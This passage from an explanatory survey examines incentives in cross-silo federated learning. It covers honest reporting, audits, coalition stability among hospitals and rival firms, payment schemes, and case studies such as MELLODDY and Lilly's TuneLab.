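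The same reasoning extends to groups. If the other silos report honestly, a group that includes the hospital makes its best forecast when the hospital also reports its true data, so the hospital expects honesty to maximize the value of every group it belongs to. Its Shapley value is an average of how much value it adds to each group. Its report doesn't affect what a group is worth without the hospital, so it expects honesty to maximize this average too. Honest reporting by everyone is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

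The argument requires all silos to agree on the model and its starting probabilities, and to believe that the test records follow that model. Each silo must also believe that the others are honest, and no silo may submit data under several names. A mediator could drop the assumption that silos believe the others are honest by paying each silo only for the value of its own data. But then a silo whose records duplicate everyone else's would earn as much as one with equally informative records that nobody else has. The Shapley value is meant to avoid this unfairness.

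Sim and colleagues tested the method with three sources on tasks that included predicting heart disease from 990 records. One source either told the truth or used one of five tricks: withholding half its data, corrupting the outcomes, submitting three copies, adding mislabelled synthetic records or adding noise to the inputs. It received its highest Shapley value on every dataset when it told the truth. But when the researchers added a lot of noise to the test records, withholding or corrupting data sometimes gave it a higher value, because noisy tests penalise less confident predictions less.

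A limited budget weakens the incentive to report honestly. In one experiment that capped rewards, a source earned the maximum whether it reported honestly or submitted three copies of its data, so it had no reason to prefer honesty. Without a separate test set, the mediator can hold back part of each source's data and score each source on the records held back from the others. Honest reporting still earned the most, but a source that submitted false records could lower the others' rewards, because those records became part of their test.

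The main obstacle in cross-silo federated learning is that the mediator has to evaluate each silo's data, which the silos cannot share. Sim and colleagues leave the federated case to future work because repeated rounds of updates make strict honesty harder to guarantee.

### What audits can catch

The alternative is to look for cheating and punish it. Kim and colleagues studied what happens when silos train for the test that the server uses. In their experiment with clothing images, nine of 30 clients discarded five of the ten categories and trained for a public benchmark that covered only the other five. Accuracy on the benchmark rose from 86.8% to 97.2%, and overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.8%. A server operator who watched only those two figures would have missed the fall in accuracy on the neglected categories, from 89.8% to 86.2%.

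Hidden tests make this harder, but they have drawbacks. When the researchers cut the weight of public tests from 100% to 20% in a simulation, the gap between measured and actual benefit shrank from 0.058 to 0.011, but the actual benefit fell from 0.341 to 0.309 and participation fell from 67% to 60%. The simulated clients earned less for honest work when fewer of its results were visible.

Auditing a sample of clients can show roughly how much harm gaming does. Kim and colleagues simulated an auditor that estimated the damage from six kinds of gaming this way. The auditor's ranking of the six had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ranking when it sampled a quarter of the clients, and 0.77 when it sampled a tenth or a half, though its estimates varied less as the sample grew. At every sample size, it flagged every kind of gaming that exceeded the limit for acceptable damage, but also wrongly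 flagged one that didn't. A federation of five hospitals could audit all of them, but each audit requires access to records or training logs that the hospital may not be allowed to show.

Privacy protection can make gaming more harmful and harder to detect. In the same experiments, adding noise to the updates increased the damage. Gaming lowered accuracy on the neglected categories by 6.3 points at the highest noise level, compared with 5.4 points without noise. Some federations also encrypt updates so that the server can recover only their sum. The server then can't measure the length of each silo's update, which Chakarov and colleagues' payment rule requires.

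The penalty needed to deter lying depends on how well audits separate liars from honest silos. In the game above, A gained 1.1 points of accuracy, worth 22,000 euros a year at the 20,000 euros per point assumed in an earlier example. Suppose a yearly audit flags a lying hospital 25% of the time and an honest one 5% of the time. The penalty then has to exceed 22,000 / 0.20 = 110,000 euros to make lying unprofitable. At that penalty, an honest hospital would expect to lose 5,500 euros a year to false alarms, which makes joining less attractive.

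Kim and colleagues describe a range of penalties high enough to deter harmful gaming but low enough to keep useful cooperation worthwhile. Their proof allows this range to be empty, although they state that the minimum penalty for deterrence never exceeds the maximum for cooperation. For example, if gaming is worth 3 and audits catch it half the time, the penalty must be at least 6 to deter it. But if a legitimate agreement between two hospitals is worth 1 to each and looks suspicious half the time, they will abandon it at any penalty above 2.

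### Contracts and repeated dealings

Yashwanth and colleagues answer the problem of false reports by arguing that institutions deal with each other repeatedly and are accountable for what they do. This is a reasonable defence against some lies, because a contract can let an auditor count a hospital's records, look for duplicates and rerun a round of training to check an update. A hospital that fails a check could lose its place in the federation and its reputation with partners it needs for other research.

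It is a weaker defence against inflated thresholds. If the threshold is defined as the accuracy of a hospital's own model on held-out records, an auditor could test that model. But if the threshold includes costs or a safety margin, no record shows the minimum the hospital would have accepted. Asking for more than one's minimum is ordinary bargaining and would be hard to define as a breach of contract.

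The threat of exclusion can sustain cooperation over many projects only if the other members notice the lie. In the game, B sees its accuracy fall from 82.4% to 80.7%, but A's real needs could equally have caused that drop.

Repeated rounds can help an institution that misreports. In a single round, A risks asking for too much. Suppose A doesn't know whether B needs 80.4% or, because of its costs, 81.4%. If A asks for 83.5% and B needs 81.4%, B refuses and A falls back from 82.4% to 80.4%. The lie is worthwhile only if A is at least 65% sure that B will stay. But FedUCA collects new thresholds in every round, so A can raise its demand a little at a time until B refuses, then lower it again. To deter this, B would have to make its refusal permanent, which would also end its own gains from the federation.

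## What changes when institutions are rivals or can form smaller groups?

An institution can leave a federation with a few others and train a model with them, so its outside options include every smaller group that would accept it, as well as training alone. A federation can therefore break up even if it satisfies individual rationality for all its members.

Suppose hospitals A and B follow one clinical protocol, and C and D follow another. Each hospital gains 5,000 euros a year from sharing a model with the hospital that follows its own protocol, and loses 2,000 for each hospital in its group that follows the other protocol. In a federation of all four, each is 1,000 euros better off than alone, so none would leave by itself. But if A and B left together, each would be 5,000 euros better off than alone.

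A division into groups is Nash stable if no institution gains by moving on its own, either to another group or to training alone. The federation of four hospitals is Nash stable but not core stable, a stricter condition under which no set of institutions would all do better by leaving together. The four hospitals gain 4,000 euros in total, but would gain 20,000 if they split into two pairs. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (Hasan, 2026) uses an example of this form to show how much potential gain a Nash-stable grouping can lose.

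### One federation or several

Whether institutions prefer one large group depends on how much data they have and how much their data differ. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, derive the exact error a silo can expect in any group. In their simplest case, each silo estimates an average, as in the length-of-stay example, and a group shares one estimate weighted by records:

expected error of silo j = noise/N + spread × [sum of the other members' squared record counts + (N − n_j)²] / N²

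Here N is the number of records in the group and n_j is the number held by silo j. The noise is the variance of individual records around their silo's true average, and the spread is the variance of the true averages across silos. The first term shrinks as the group grows. The second is the error added by using other silos' data, and it rises with their share of the records.

If M silos have n records each, the formula simplifies to

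expected error = spread + (noise/n − spread)/M

A silo on its own has an error of noise/n, which moves towards the spread as more silos join. Sharing therefore helps everyone if each silo has fewer than noise/spread records, and harms everyone above that number. With the earlier standard deviation of five days, the threshold is 25 records if the hospitals' true averages vary with a standard deviation of one day, and 100 records if they vary with a standard deviation of half a day.

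Silos of different sizes can disagree about the best group. Donahue and Kleinberg give an example with a noise of 10 and a spread of 1, so the limit is ten records. Hospitals A and B have five records each, and C has 25.

| Grouping | A's error | B's error | C's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| A with B, C alone | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| B with C, A alone | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
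| All three together | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

C, with 25 records, would like to share with only one small hospital, which would add some records without pulling the model far from C's own patients. But B, with five records, does better sharing with A, because C's records would far outweigh B's in a shared model. In a federation of all three, C does slightly worse than it would alone, so it leaves. The only stable grouping is A and B sharing while C trains alone. If C also had five records, all three would share, and if all three had 25, each would train alone.

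The stable grouping in this example also has the lowest total error when every record counts equally, but this isn't true of every stable grouping. *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021) shows that the grouping with the lowest total error can be found by starting with the smallest silo, adding the others in order of size, and stopping when the next one would do better alone. It also proves that the total error of any stable grouping is at most nine times the lowest possible. There is no such limit when a server insists on a single federation or when every silo trains alone.

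In this model, silos know how many records every silo has, but not whether their own patients are unusual. A hospital that knows its patients stay much longer than average would be more reluctant to share than the formula predicts.

Personalised models make large groups more stable, but some members may still do better in a smaller group. In another of Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, three hospitals have 30 records each and a fourth has 300. Each hospital mixes the shared model with its own in the best proportion. All four do better together than alone, but the three small ones would do better still without the large one, with an error of 0.278 instead of 0.280.

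If each hospital can instead choose a separate weight for every other hospital's model, the small hospitals' error in the full federation falls to 0.269 and no hospital wants to leave. A hospital in the full federation can still get any model that a smaller group could build, by giving the hospitals outside that group a weight of zero. However, this requires someone to see each silo's model separately, so it doesn't work in a federation that encrypts individual updates.

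### Paying groups to stay together

In clustered federated learning, the server sorts silos into groups and trains one model for each group. Hasan adds payments. A group's surplus is the value of its model minus the coordinator's and members' costs. The coordinator sells the model's service, pays the members and keeps the rest.

The payment scheme gives each pair of participants a number, possibly negative, for how well they fit together, and each of the two earns that amount if they are in the same group. A participant's utility is the sum of these amounts over the other members of its group. The scheme is budget-feasible if the utilities in every possible group add up to no more than that group's surplus.

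This rule guarantees that a Nash-stable grouping exists. Suppose a participant's pair numbers add up to 3 in its present group and would add up to 5 in another. Moving gains it 2 and affects no other pairs, so the total over all pairs that share a group also rises by 2. Every selfish move therefore raises the total. Because there are only finitely many groupings, the moves must end at one that nobody wants to leave. Splitting each group's surplus equally doesn't guarantee this, and participants can keep cycling through the same groupings.

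Hasan tested the rule on CIFAR-10 photographs with four participants, who each held between 800 and 3,200 images in different mixes of categories. Four participants can form 15 groups, and he trained a model for each group 25 times, in each of five random divisions of the data. He valued each model at its accuracy above guessing, multiplied by the number of members in the group and a fixed price.

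| Arrangement | Average total value after costs |
|---|---|
| Pair payments | 20.7 |
| Everyone alone | 20.1 |
| Groups chosen by similarity of data (IFCA, an earlier method) | 18.2 |
| One federation trained with FedAvg | 15.3 |

Pair payments led to the best possible grouping in all five divisions of the data, after at most four moves. In three divisions the best grouping was everyone training alone, and in the other two it was one pair and two participants alone. The method helped mainly by avoiding a harmful federation, and it gained 3% over training alone. Equal splitting had no stable grouping in three of the five divisions.

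Requiring a stable grouping reduced value by more when models were worth a fifth as much and costs stayed the same. Two of the five cases dropped out because one participant's data were not worth the cost of using them. In the other three, the best stable grouping had 4%, 18% and 23% less value than the best grouping overall.

The test is less informative about hospitals than about firms that sell data services, because it sets a participant's utility from working alone at zero. The coordinator therefore keeps the whole value of a model trained on one participant's data. Hasan notes that the test can subtract a positive outside option, such as a hospital's own model, but the coordinator would then have to pay more from the same surplus. He also assumes that the coordinator knows every group's value and every participant's costs. He tests only for moves by one participant at a time, which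 may not be enough, as the hospitals with two protocols show.

### When a better model helps a rival more

The analysis of such groups assumes that a silo cares only about what happens in its own group. Competing firms also care about how good their rivals' models are. A bank may earn less even if the accuracy of its fraud detection improves by two percentage points, if the same improvement helps a competitor more.

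*Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market* gives a formula for two firms that set their prices at the same time, which shows when this happens. That 2024 paper computes the profit of firm A as

profit of A = [(2 − s²) × v_A − s × v_B]² / [(1 − s²) × (4 − s²)²]

Here v_A and v_B measure how much customers value each firm's service, and s, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the services are. Suppose two banks offer services that customers value at 100 each, with s = 0.8. Federated learning raises the accuracy of each bank's model by two points. Bank A runs branches, and its customers value each point of accuracy at 1. Bank B is an app marketed mainly for its fraud protection, and its customers value each point at 3.

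| Situation | Value of A's service | Value of B's service | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 100 | 100 | 772 | 772 |
| Both gain two points, each worth 1 to both banks' customers | 102 | 102 | 803 | 803 |
| Both gain two points, each worth 1 at A and 3 at B | 102 | 106 | 715 | 963 |

In the last case, A's model improves, but its profit falls by 7%. Its customers now find B more attractive, so A cuts its price from 16.7 to 16.0 to limit the loss. At this level of similarity, A loses whenever the value of B's service rises more than 1.7 times as much as the value of A's. If s were 0.5, the limit would be 3.5 times, and A would gain from joining.

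A rival can also gain more from sharing simply because it starts with less data. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) uses the example of taxi companies whose models cut costs by scheduling drivers better. If two firms compete by choosing how much to supply, sharing benefits a firm only if twice its own cost saving exceeds s times its rival's saving, where s measures how similar their services are. If s is again 0.8 and imperfect predictions add a cost proportional to 1/n for a firm with n records, the paper's formulas imply that a firm loses by sharing when it has more than about 1.6 times its rival's data. For a harder task, where the added cost falls only as 1/√n, the limit is about 1.7 times. With the easier task and much less similar services (s = 0.3), it is 2.6 times.

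These figures fit Tsoy and Konstantinov's two main conclusions, that sharing is more attractive when products are less alike and when the learning task is harder. Here too, the institution with the most data is the first to refuse.

When institutions compete, each one's outside option depends on what the others do. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) defines a firm's profit as its market share times its precision, the chance that a visiting customer accepts its offer. In the simplest version, a firm's market share is its precision divided by the sum of all firms' precisions. For example, if firm A has a precision of 0.8 and firms B and C have 0.6 each, A's market share is 0.4 and its profit is 0.32.

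| Who shares | A's precision | B's and C's precision | A's market share | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.8 | 0.6 | 40.0% | 0.320 |
| B and C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 36.4% | 0.291 |
| All three | 0.9 | 0.9 | 33.3% | 0.300 |

If B and C are going to share anyway, A earns more by joining them than by staying out, but less than it did before anyone shared. A test of whether A will join would therefore predict that it refuses if the test compared A's profit in the federation only with its profit today, and that it joins if the comparison were with what A would earn if B and C federated without it.

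### Giving rivals different models

A server can limit the damage by giving the weaker firm a weaker model. Colin-Mourre and colleagues propose a contract that raises every firm's precision by the same factor, so that relative market shares don't change. The firm with the most data receives everyone's data, and each of the others receives enough to raise its precision by that same factor.

Suppose two firms have precisions of 0.8 and 0.6 alone, and a model trained on all their data would reach 0.88.

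| Contract | Precisions | Profit of the larger firm | Profit of the smaller firm | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.457 | 0.257 | 0.714 |
| Full sharing | 0.88 and 0.88 | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.880 |
| Equal gain | 0.88 and 0.66 | 0.503 | 0.283 | 0.786 |

Full sharing produces the most total profit, but the larger firm would refuse it. Under the equal-gain contract, both firms earn 10% more than before. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that no other contract makes one firm better off without hurting another, and that no firm gains by hiding some of its records.

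The firms in this contract give their actual records to a trusted party, which passes on the agreed share. In a federation, the server would instead have to produce a model of the agreed quality, as in accuracy shaping. The contract also assumes that all the firms' data come from the same distribution and that everyone knows how precision grows with data. The earlier objection to withholding a better model also applies here for hospitals that compete for patients.

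### Keeping a silo's data away from its rivals

Another option is to put rivals in separate groups. This is difficult because an institution can still help a rival through a third party. If bank A's updates improve a shop's model, and the shop's updates improve bank B's model, then A has helped its rival.

FedEgoists, a method from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, rules out such chains. It also excludes free-riders by letting a silo benefit from others only if at least one other silo benefits from it. The server needs to know how useful each silo's data are to every other silo, which it estimates by training an auxiliary network, and which silos are rivals, which they report in confidence. It then forms groups in three steps:

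- It divides the silos into sets that contain no rivals.
- It splits each set into groups in which help can flow from every member to every other, directly or through other members.
- It merges groups if this helps their members without bringing rivals together or creating a free-rider.

Chen and colleagues prove that when the procedure ends, no groups can merge to their advantage without breaking one of the two rules.

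FedEgoists was tested with ten silos on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 5% to 40% of all pairs of silos chosen at random as rivals. Eight other federated methods, which trained within the rival-free groups formed by the first two steps of FedEgoists, did worse on average than training alone in all 20 settings. FedEgoists did better than training alone in 19 settings, by 0.04 to 5 percentage points, and worse in one, by 2.7 points. Several of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs.

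The team also used intensive-care records from ten American hospitals to predict deaths in hospital, and assumed that three pairs of the five large hospitals were rivals. FedEgoists put two large hospitals in one group and the other eight in a second. Its average AUROC was 0.748, compared with 0.580 for training alone, 0.686 for FedAvg and 0.726 for the best of the other methods.

The average gain overstates how much the method helps a typical hospital. About two thirds of the total gain came from three hospitals whose local models scored below 0.4, which is worse than guessing. One small hospital scored 0.569 with FedEgoists and 0.680 alone, although its local score varied widely between runs. The two rules require that every member gives and receives help, but they don't require that it does better than it would alone, so this hospital could follow both and still have a reason to leave.

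Separating rivals also shrinks the groups. If all the banks in a city compete with each other, no two can share a group, so the method can only match each bank with institutions from other places or industries.

### Paying for the help a rival receives

Transfers can keep rivals in one federation if the total gain is large enough. In the two-bank example, joining costs A 57 in profit and brings B 191, so any payment from B to A between those amounts leaves both better off. Reimbursing A only for its data costs would not be enough, because it would not cover A's loss of customers. Procaccia and colleagues show that paying each silo exactly what its records cost makes honest reporting the best strategy, but their model does not include rivalry.

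CoCoGen+, from Nguyen, Van Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, includes that loss in the payment. An organisation's utility is its revenue from a better shared model, minus computing costs and a server fee, minus a competition loss, plus transfers. For each rival, the formulas are

competition loss = φ × intensity × (rival's local loss − own local loss)

transfer received = ξ × intensity × (rival's local loss − own local loss)

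The intensity, from 0 to 1, measures how much two organisations compete. The factor φ is the rival's revenue per unit of the gap between their local models, and ξ is the payment rate, which must not exceed the smallest φ. For example, if bank A's local model has a loss of 0.4 and its rival's has a loss of 0.6, with an intensity of 0.5 and a φ of 300, A loses 30 by helping its rival. If ξ is 90, the rival pays A 9. The transfers add up to zero because one organisation always receives what the other pays.

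Organisations in this framework decide how many synthetic records to generate with an AI model to fill gaps in their own data. More records improve the shared model, but generating them takes computing time and helps rivals. Nguyen and colleagues prove that each training round has exactly one Nash equilibrium if organisations can choose fractions of a record.

The simulations used ten organisations and averaged results over 30 random draws. The table shows the gain in social welfare on CIFAR-10 over ordinary federated learning without synthetic data or competition.

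| Competition | Without transfers | With transfers | If nobody competed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 78.7 | 81.2 | 87.0 |
| Moderate | 43.1 | 56.4 | 87.0 |
| Strong | 14.1 | 32.6 | 87.0 |

Strong competition removes most of the gain, because organisations generate less data to avoid helping their rivals. Across the three image datasets, transfers recovered between 23% and 39% of the welfare lost to competition. This is roughly what the parameters suggest, since a payment rate of 90 and an average φ of 300 mean that transfers covered about 30% of each direct competition loss. Raising the payment rate from 10 to 200 doubled the amount of synthetic data for clothing images and increased it by a third for CIFAR-100.

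The figures are calculated from the utility formula, using learning curves fitted to real training runs and randomly drawn revenues. They show how the mechanism responds to competition, but they don't estimate what a bank would earn. The framework covers a single round, and Nguyen and colleagues leave the effect on training over many rounds to future work. Every organisation's utility stayed at or above zero, which meets only the older, weaker form of individual rationality.

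The transfers also depend on local losses that the server predicts from the number of records, so an organisation that overstates its records would receive more. The intensity and φ are even harder to establish because they describe how customers would respond to a better competitor. Each bank knows its own customers best and has good reason not to share that knowledge with its rival.

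## What makes institutions join in practice?

Working federations settle most questions about rivals and unequal members before training begins, when they choose whom to invite and write the contracts. The main source on this is an interview study by Kuo and colleagues, who spoke with 21 people for 30 to 60 minutes each between May and September 2025. Ten worked for platforms, the organisations that supply software and support for federated learning, and seven were researchers. Only four came from institutions that hold data and would use the model.

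The answers are self-reports from people who already had an interest in federated learning. A hospital that tested a shared model, found its own better and declined is unlikely to be among them, so the study can't show how often poor accuracy keeps institutions out. Ten of the 21 discussed only systems that had not reached deployment. One of the four data holders, at a financial firm, said the firm had never had to make its data consistent with an outside organisation's. Kuo and colleagues add that their view is mostly American and that most of the projects were in healthcare or finance.

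The study compared its interviews with the abstracts of the 200 most cited papers on cross-silo federated learning. The papers concentrate on reducing communication and coping with data heterogeneity, while the interviewees talked more about institutions that had barely heard of federated learning and about who would run the system. The method exaggerates this contrast somewhat because, in each of six areas, the team kept only the most frequent challenge from the abstracts and the most frequent from the interviews. Topics that both groups mentioned fairly often could therefore drop out.

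### Why projects start or stall

Interest in a trial often did not lead to a working system. One researcher said a finance project failed because the researchers wanted the product more than the company did. Another interviewee credited a healthcare project's success to an existing need. A platform employee said there was little point in approaching a hospital unless some of its staff were already keen on federated learning.

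This fits individual rationality if the outside option is the system an institution already has. That system needs no new approvals or engineers, so the shared model has to be enough of an improvement to justify both. But the theory also treats each institution as a single decision-maker, which few hospitals are. Each institution's legal team has to approve the project, and a better aggregation weight won't resolve a legal objection. The IT department may also refuse the access that the software needs. Suppose three offices at each of five hospitals would each approve with a probability of 90%, independently. Each hospital would then join with a probability of 73%, and all five would join only 21% of the time.

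Some institutions also expect more from a federated model than the theory assumes. A platform developer told Kuo and colleagues that clients want the federated model to match one trained on pooled data, even when the law forbids pooling, so they could be disappointed by a model that outperforms every member's own.

Institutions also look for benefits other than accuracy. Swift (2025), the network that carries payment messages between banks, ran a fraud-detection trial with 13 banks on ten million artificial transactions. The shared model was twice as effective as one trained on a single bank's data, though a trial on artificial transactions can't show what any real bank would gain. In Swift's account, managers at ANZ and BNY explained their banks' participation in terms of an industry-wide response and raising security for everyone. Such statements are partly publicity, but a bank does benefit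 when fraud becomes harder elsewhere in the payment chain. In one medical project in the interview study, the clients joined because a research programme compensated them.

### A contract and a coordinator

All the interviewees described projects between organisations that already had a relationship and had signed contracts. A member under contract does not decide in every round whether to send an update, although the per-round participation checks assume it does. The contract can't prevent a false update, but it gives the other members a legal remedy, and Kuo and colleagues found that this remedy creates enough trust for projects to go ahead.

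Every deployed system also had one trusted coordinator, usually the member leading the consortium and sometimes a platform. The coordinator signs up members, arranges contracts, combines the updates and monitors training. This reduces negotiation, since ten institutions would need 45 agreements if each pair made its own, but only nine if one of them led. The financial firm said that its outside partners wanted to talk only to the firm, not to each other.

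Most published mechanisms assume a neutral server, but a leading member has interests of its own. One interviewee described a consortium with an inner circle of experienced institutions that made the decisions and an outer circle that was happy to take part for the benefits. Outer members accept rules they did not write, and whether they stay may depend as much on those rules as on the model.

Some questions remain open even after everyone has signed. The law firm Goodwin's *Proprietary Data and Specialist AI* (2026) finds no established answers to who owns the improvements that members' data bring to a shared model, or what rights a member keeps if its data have visibly shaped the result. A drug company can't quantify its utility from joining if it doesn't know who will own a discovery made with the model.

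### Partners of the same size

The clearest worry about incentives that Kuo and colleagues report is that members with the least data gain the most. Federations therefore tend to form among institutions of similar size. They require roughly equal contributions and give everyone the final model. None of the clients or platforms was actively considering the published methods for measuring contributions. The only real-world use the team found was by academic researchers, on a system separate from the members' network.

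The opening example, in which hospitals A, B and C hold 600, 300 and 100 records, shows why such a rule works only among similar institutions. The table gives the hospitals' expected squared errors.

| Hospital | Alone | All three share all records | Only A and B share | Each shares 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.032 | 0.088 |
| B | 0.083 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.154 |
| C | 0.250 | 0.201 | 0.250 | 0.194 |

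If every hospital may share only as many records as the smallest one has, A and B do far better training alone, so they leave. A consortium that wants equal contributions therefore has to exclude C, which has the most to gain. Under Donahue and Kleinberg's formula, silos of equal size either all gain from sharing or all lose.

Payments could make a larger group possible in this example. Admitting C raises B's error by 0.012, lowers C's by 0.049 and benefits A slightly. C could compensate B and still keep most of its gain. The interviews don't show that members would refuse such a deal. One platform employee thought that how to value members' data would have to be worked out case by case, starting from the benefit to all members. Four interviewees were interested in a marketplace that connects data owners.

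### What ten drug companies gave and received

MELLODDY was a federation of ten competing drug companies that ran from 2019 to 2022, with funding from a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry. It trained models to predict how small molecules behave in laboratory tests (assays). In *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022) report that the federation trained on about 100 million measurements on 20 million compounds for the main tasks, most of them trade secrets, and some two billion more from auxiliary tests.

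The companies trained the first layers of their models together, but each kept its own final layer, which made the predictions for its own assays, so rivals never saw what the others were testing for. As in FedAvg, companies with more data had more influence on the shared layers. The project also tried more equal weights, but they worked less well.

All ten companies ended up with better models than they had trained alone. The federation typically closed 4% of the gap to a perfect model in classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% in estimating how active they are. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review, reports that the companies' own classification models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Closing 4% of the gap would raise a model's score from 0.7 to 0.712.

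The computing budget for the third year was 1.189 million dollars, or about 119,000 dollars per company if split equally. Each company also spent staff time preparing its data to a common manual and running its own part of the platform. A gain of 0.012 might not justify that money and time under a threshold based on accuracy alone. But the gains were larger for tests of safety and of how the body processes a drug, and for assays that were still producing data. The models also made confident predictions for about 10% more of the unfamiliar molecules (the review gives 12%), which matters to a company that designs new ones. Ola Engkvist, a chemist at AstraZeneca who worked on the project, called it an experiment to understand the technology.

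The interviewees' complaint about unequal benefits also came up here. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) quotes Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, as saying that companies that put in a lot of data got little out, while those that put in a little got more. This is one person's account, but it agrees with the theory. *MELLODDY* (2022), the project's scientific paper, also reports that the returns from additional data shrank as the total grew.

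The companies could not easily have corrected the imbalance with Shapley payments because they used secure aggregation, a form of encryption that reveals only the sum of the updates and so hides how much each company contributed. Oldenhof and colleagues considered having members calculate their own scores, but the scheme would need checks against dishonest reporting. Pejó and Jaramillo Velez, in *Inferring Contributions in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, still describe the problem as largely unexplored.

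Secure aggregation also prevents institutions from choosing freely in each round whether to take part. Oldenhof and colleagues found that an attacker who saw one company's update could tell with over 90% accuracy whether a given compound was in its data. The sum of ten updates reveals only that some company used the compound. But if one company drops out and the trace of the compound disappears, the others know whose it was. All partners therefore had to stay connected throughout training, and the team suggests a legal rule that members may join or leave only in groups. This protection would fail if silos sat out some rounds and returned in others, as in the FedUCA experiments.

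### Entry in exchange for data

Eli Lilly's TuneLab, launched in 2025, publishes a price of entry. Lilly gives selected biotech companies access to models trained on its own research data, which it values at more than a billion dollars. The companies retrain the models on their results and send back updates. Revvity Signals' *TuneLab-at-Revvity Federated Learning Program* (2026) sets out the terms for customers of that software firm:

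- A member contributes at least 1,000 experimental results a year, for example 200 molecules with five tests each. Older data count.
- It signs a legal agreement with Lilly and shares its laboratory protocols, which Lilly compares with its own.
- It receives the models, credits for running them, and up to five free licences for each of three software products for one year.
- Outside firms chosen by Lilly combine the updates and send back the new models.

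This resembles the rule for the three hospitals, under which the server gives the full model to anyone who contributes a fixed minimum. Lilly has also committed its own data, as Karimireddy and colleagues suggested a server could do, so it had a reward to offer before anyone else contributed. Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's new AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch* reports that the platform launched with 18 models and that Lilly asks for no rights to its partners' intellectual property.

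Like the fixed ceiling in IAFL, the minimum itself gives a member no reason to contribute more than 1,000 results. If fifty companies joined on these terms and each gave the minimum, Lilly would benefit from 50,000 results a year. One reason to contribute more, according to Revvity Signals, is that retraining fits the models more closely to a member's own research.

Amsen reports that Lilly's TuneLab had received more than 600 applications and accepted only about 50 by April 2026, after interviews about the quality of each applicant's science. Many mechanisms are designed to help a server satisfy reluctant silos, but Lilly already had something that hundreds of small companies wanted, and it had to decide whose data were good enough. Its check of protocols also serves partly as an audit, although it can't reveal whether a company reports its results truthfully.

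### A test against going alone

Another group of drug companies has compared a federated model directly with the outside option. Apheris, which runs the platform, reports in *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025) that Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson to train OpenFold3, a public model that predicts the shape of a protein with a drug molecule attached. Each company contributed several thousand structures from its own laboratories, and the joint training took less than ten weeks.

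The federated model scored about ten percentage points higher than the strongest public model on both accuracy measures, tested on 1,056 private structures that the companies had held back from training. Apheris also reports that the federated model outperformed every model adapted to a single company's data. Individual rationality requires this comparison, and here it involves real competitors and real data. However, the headline scores pool all five companies' structures, while each company cares about its own, and Apheris sells the service it is evaluating. The companies' contributions were also similar in size, which makes this a favourable case and matches the pattern that Kuo and colleagues describe.

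The test also suggests a practical use for participation thresholds. A federation can run a short pilot and let every member compare the result with its own model on its own held-out data before asking for a longer commitment. The companies would still have to agree on who pays for the pilot if some of them decline.

### Leaving after the contract ends

Three of the people Kuo and colleagues interviewed wanted opt-out guarantees, which let an institution withdraw its contribution later without forcing the others to start again. One researcher said such guarantees would allow more organisations to take part, because it is hard to decide once and for all which data to include. Ordinary contracts offer little help because, as Goodwin points out, a model may go on reflecting what it learned even after its owner has deleted the original files.

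The proposed solution is to merge the members' models only once. Each institution trains separately, and the server averages the results in a single step. In the opening example, the shared estimate was 5.98 days, and B's average of 5.8 had a weight of 0.3. If B leaves, the server subtracts its share and rescales:

(5.98 − 0.3 × 5.8) / 0.7 = 6.06 days

This is exactly what A and C would have produced without B. After many rounds of training, B's contribution can't be subtracted this way, because its early updates have affected everything that A and C did later. However, averaging neural networks that have trained apart for a long time is risky, and by merging only once, the institutions lose whatever they would have gained from further rounds.

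An easy exit can also expose the member that leaves. Anyone who has the merged model both with and without B, and knows the weights, can recover B's model. In the example, (5.98 − 0.7 × 6.06) / 0.3 ≈ 5.8. The same arithmetic works for every parameter of a neural network. MELLODDY's rule about leaving in groups addresses this danger, but it takes away the individual right to withdraw that the interviewees wanted.

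Most institutions will decide whether to leave when their contract comes up for renewal. Theories of repeated participation apply well to this decision if each period represents a contract year instead of a training round. Leaving mid-training depends mostly on the contract's penalties. Suppose a hospital's own model is right for 80% of patients and the federation's for 82%. Next year the federation's model will reach 82.5%, while the hospital's copy of the old one will slip to 81%. Renewal is then worth 1.5 points. If the contract requires members to give back the model when they leave, the hospital would have only its own 80% model, and renewal is worth 2.5 points. The clause therefore adds as much incentive to stay as one more point of accuracy would.

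MELLODDY's aftermath suggests that a successful federation does not automatically continue. CORDIS's *MachinE Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug DiscoverY*, the project's report on the European Commission's research site, announced plans for a follow-on in 2023 and a paid service for other drug companies. By 2026, Amsen described MELLODDY as a completed project from which newer ones, including TuneLab, had learned. Engkvist suggested that companies might do better to generate and publish new data together than to take on more complex federated learning. AstraZeneca is part of one such public project, Ligand-AI, and has also signed up with three other companies for Apheris' next federation, which will predict how strongly molecules bind to proteins.
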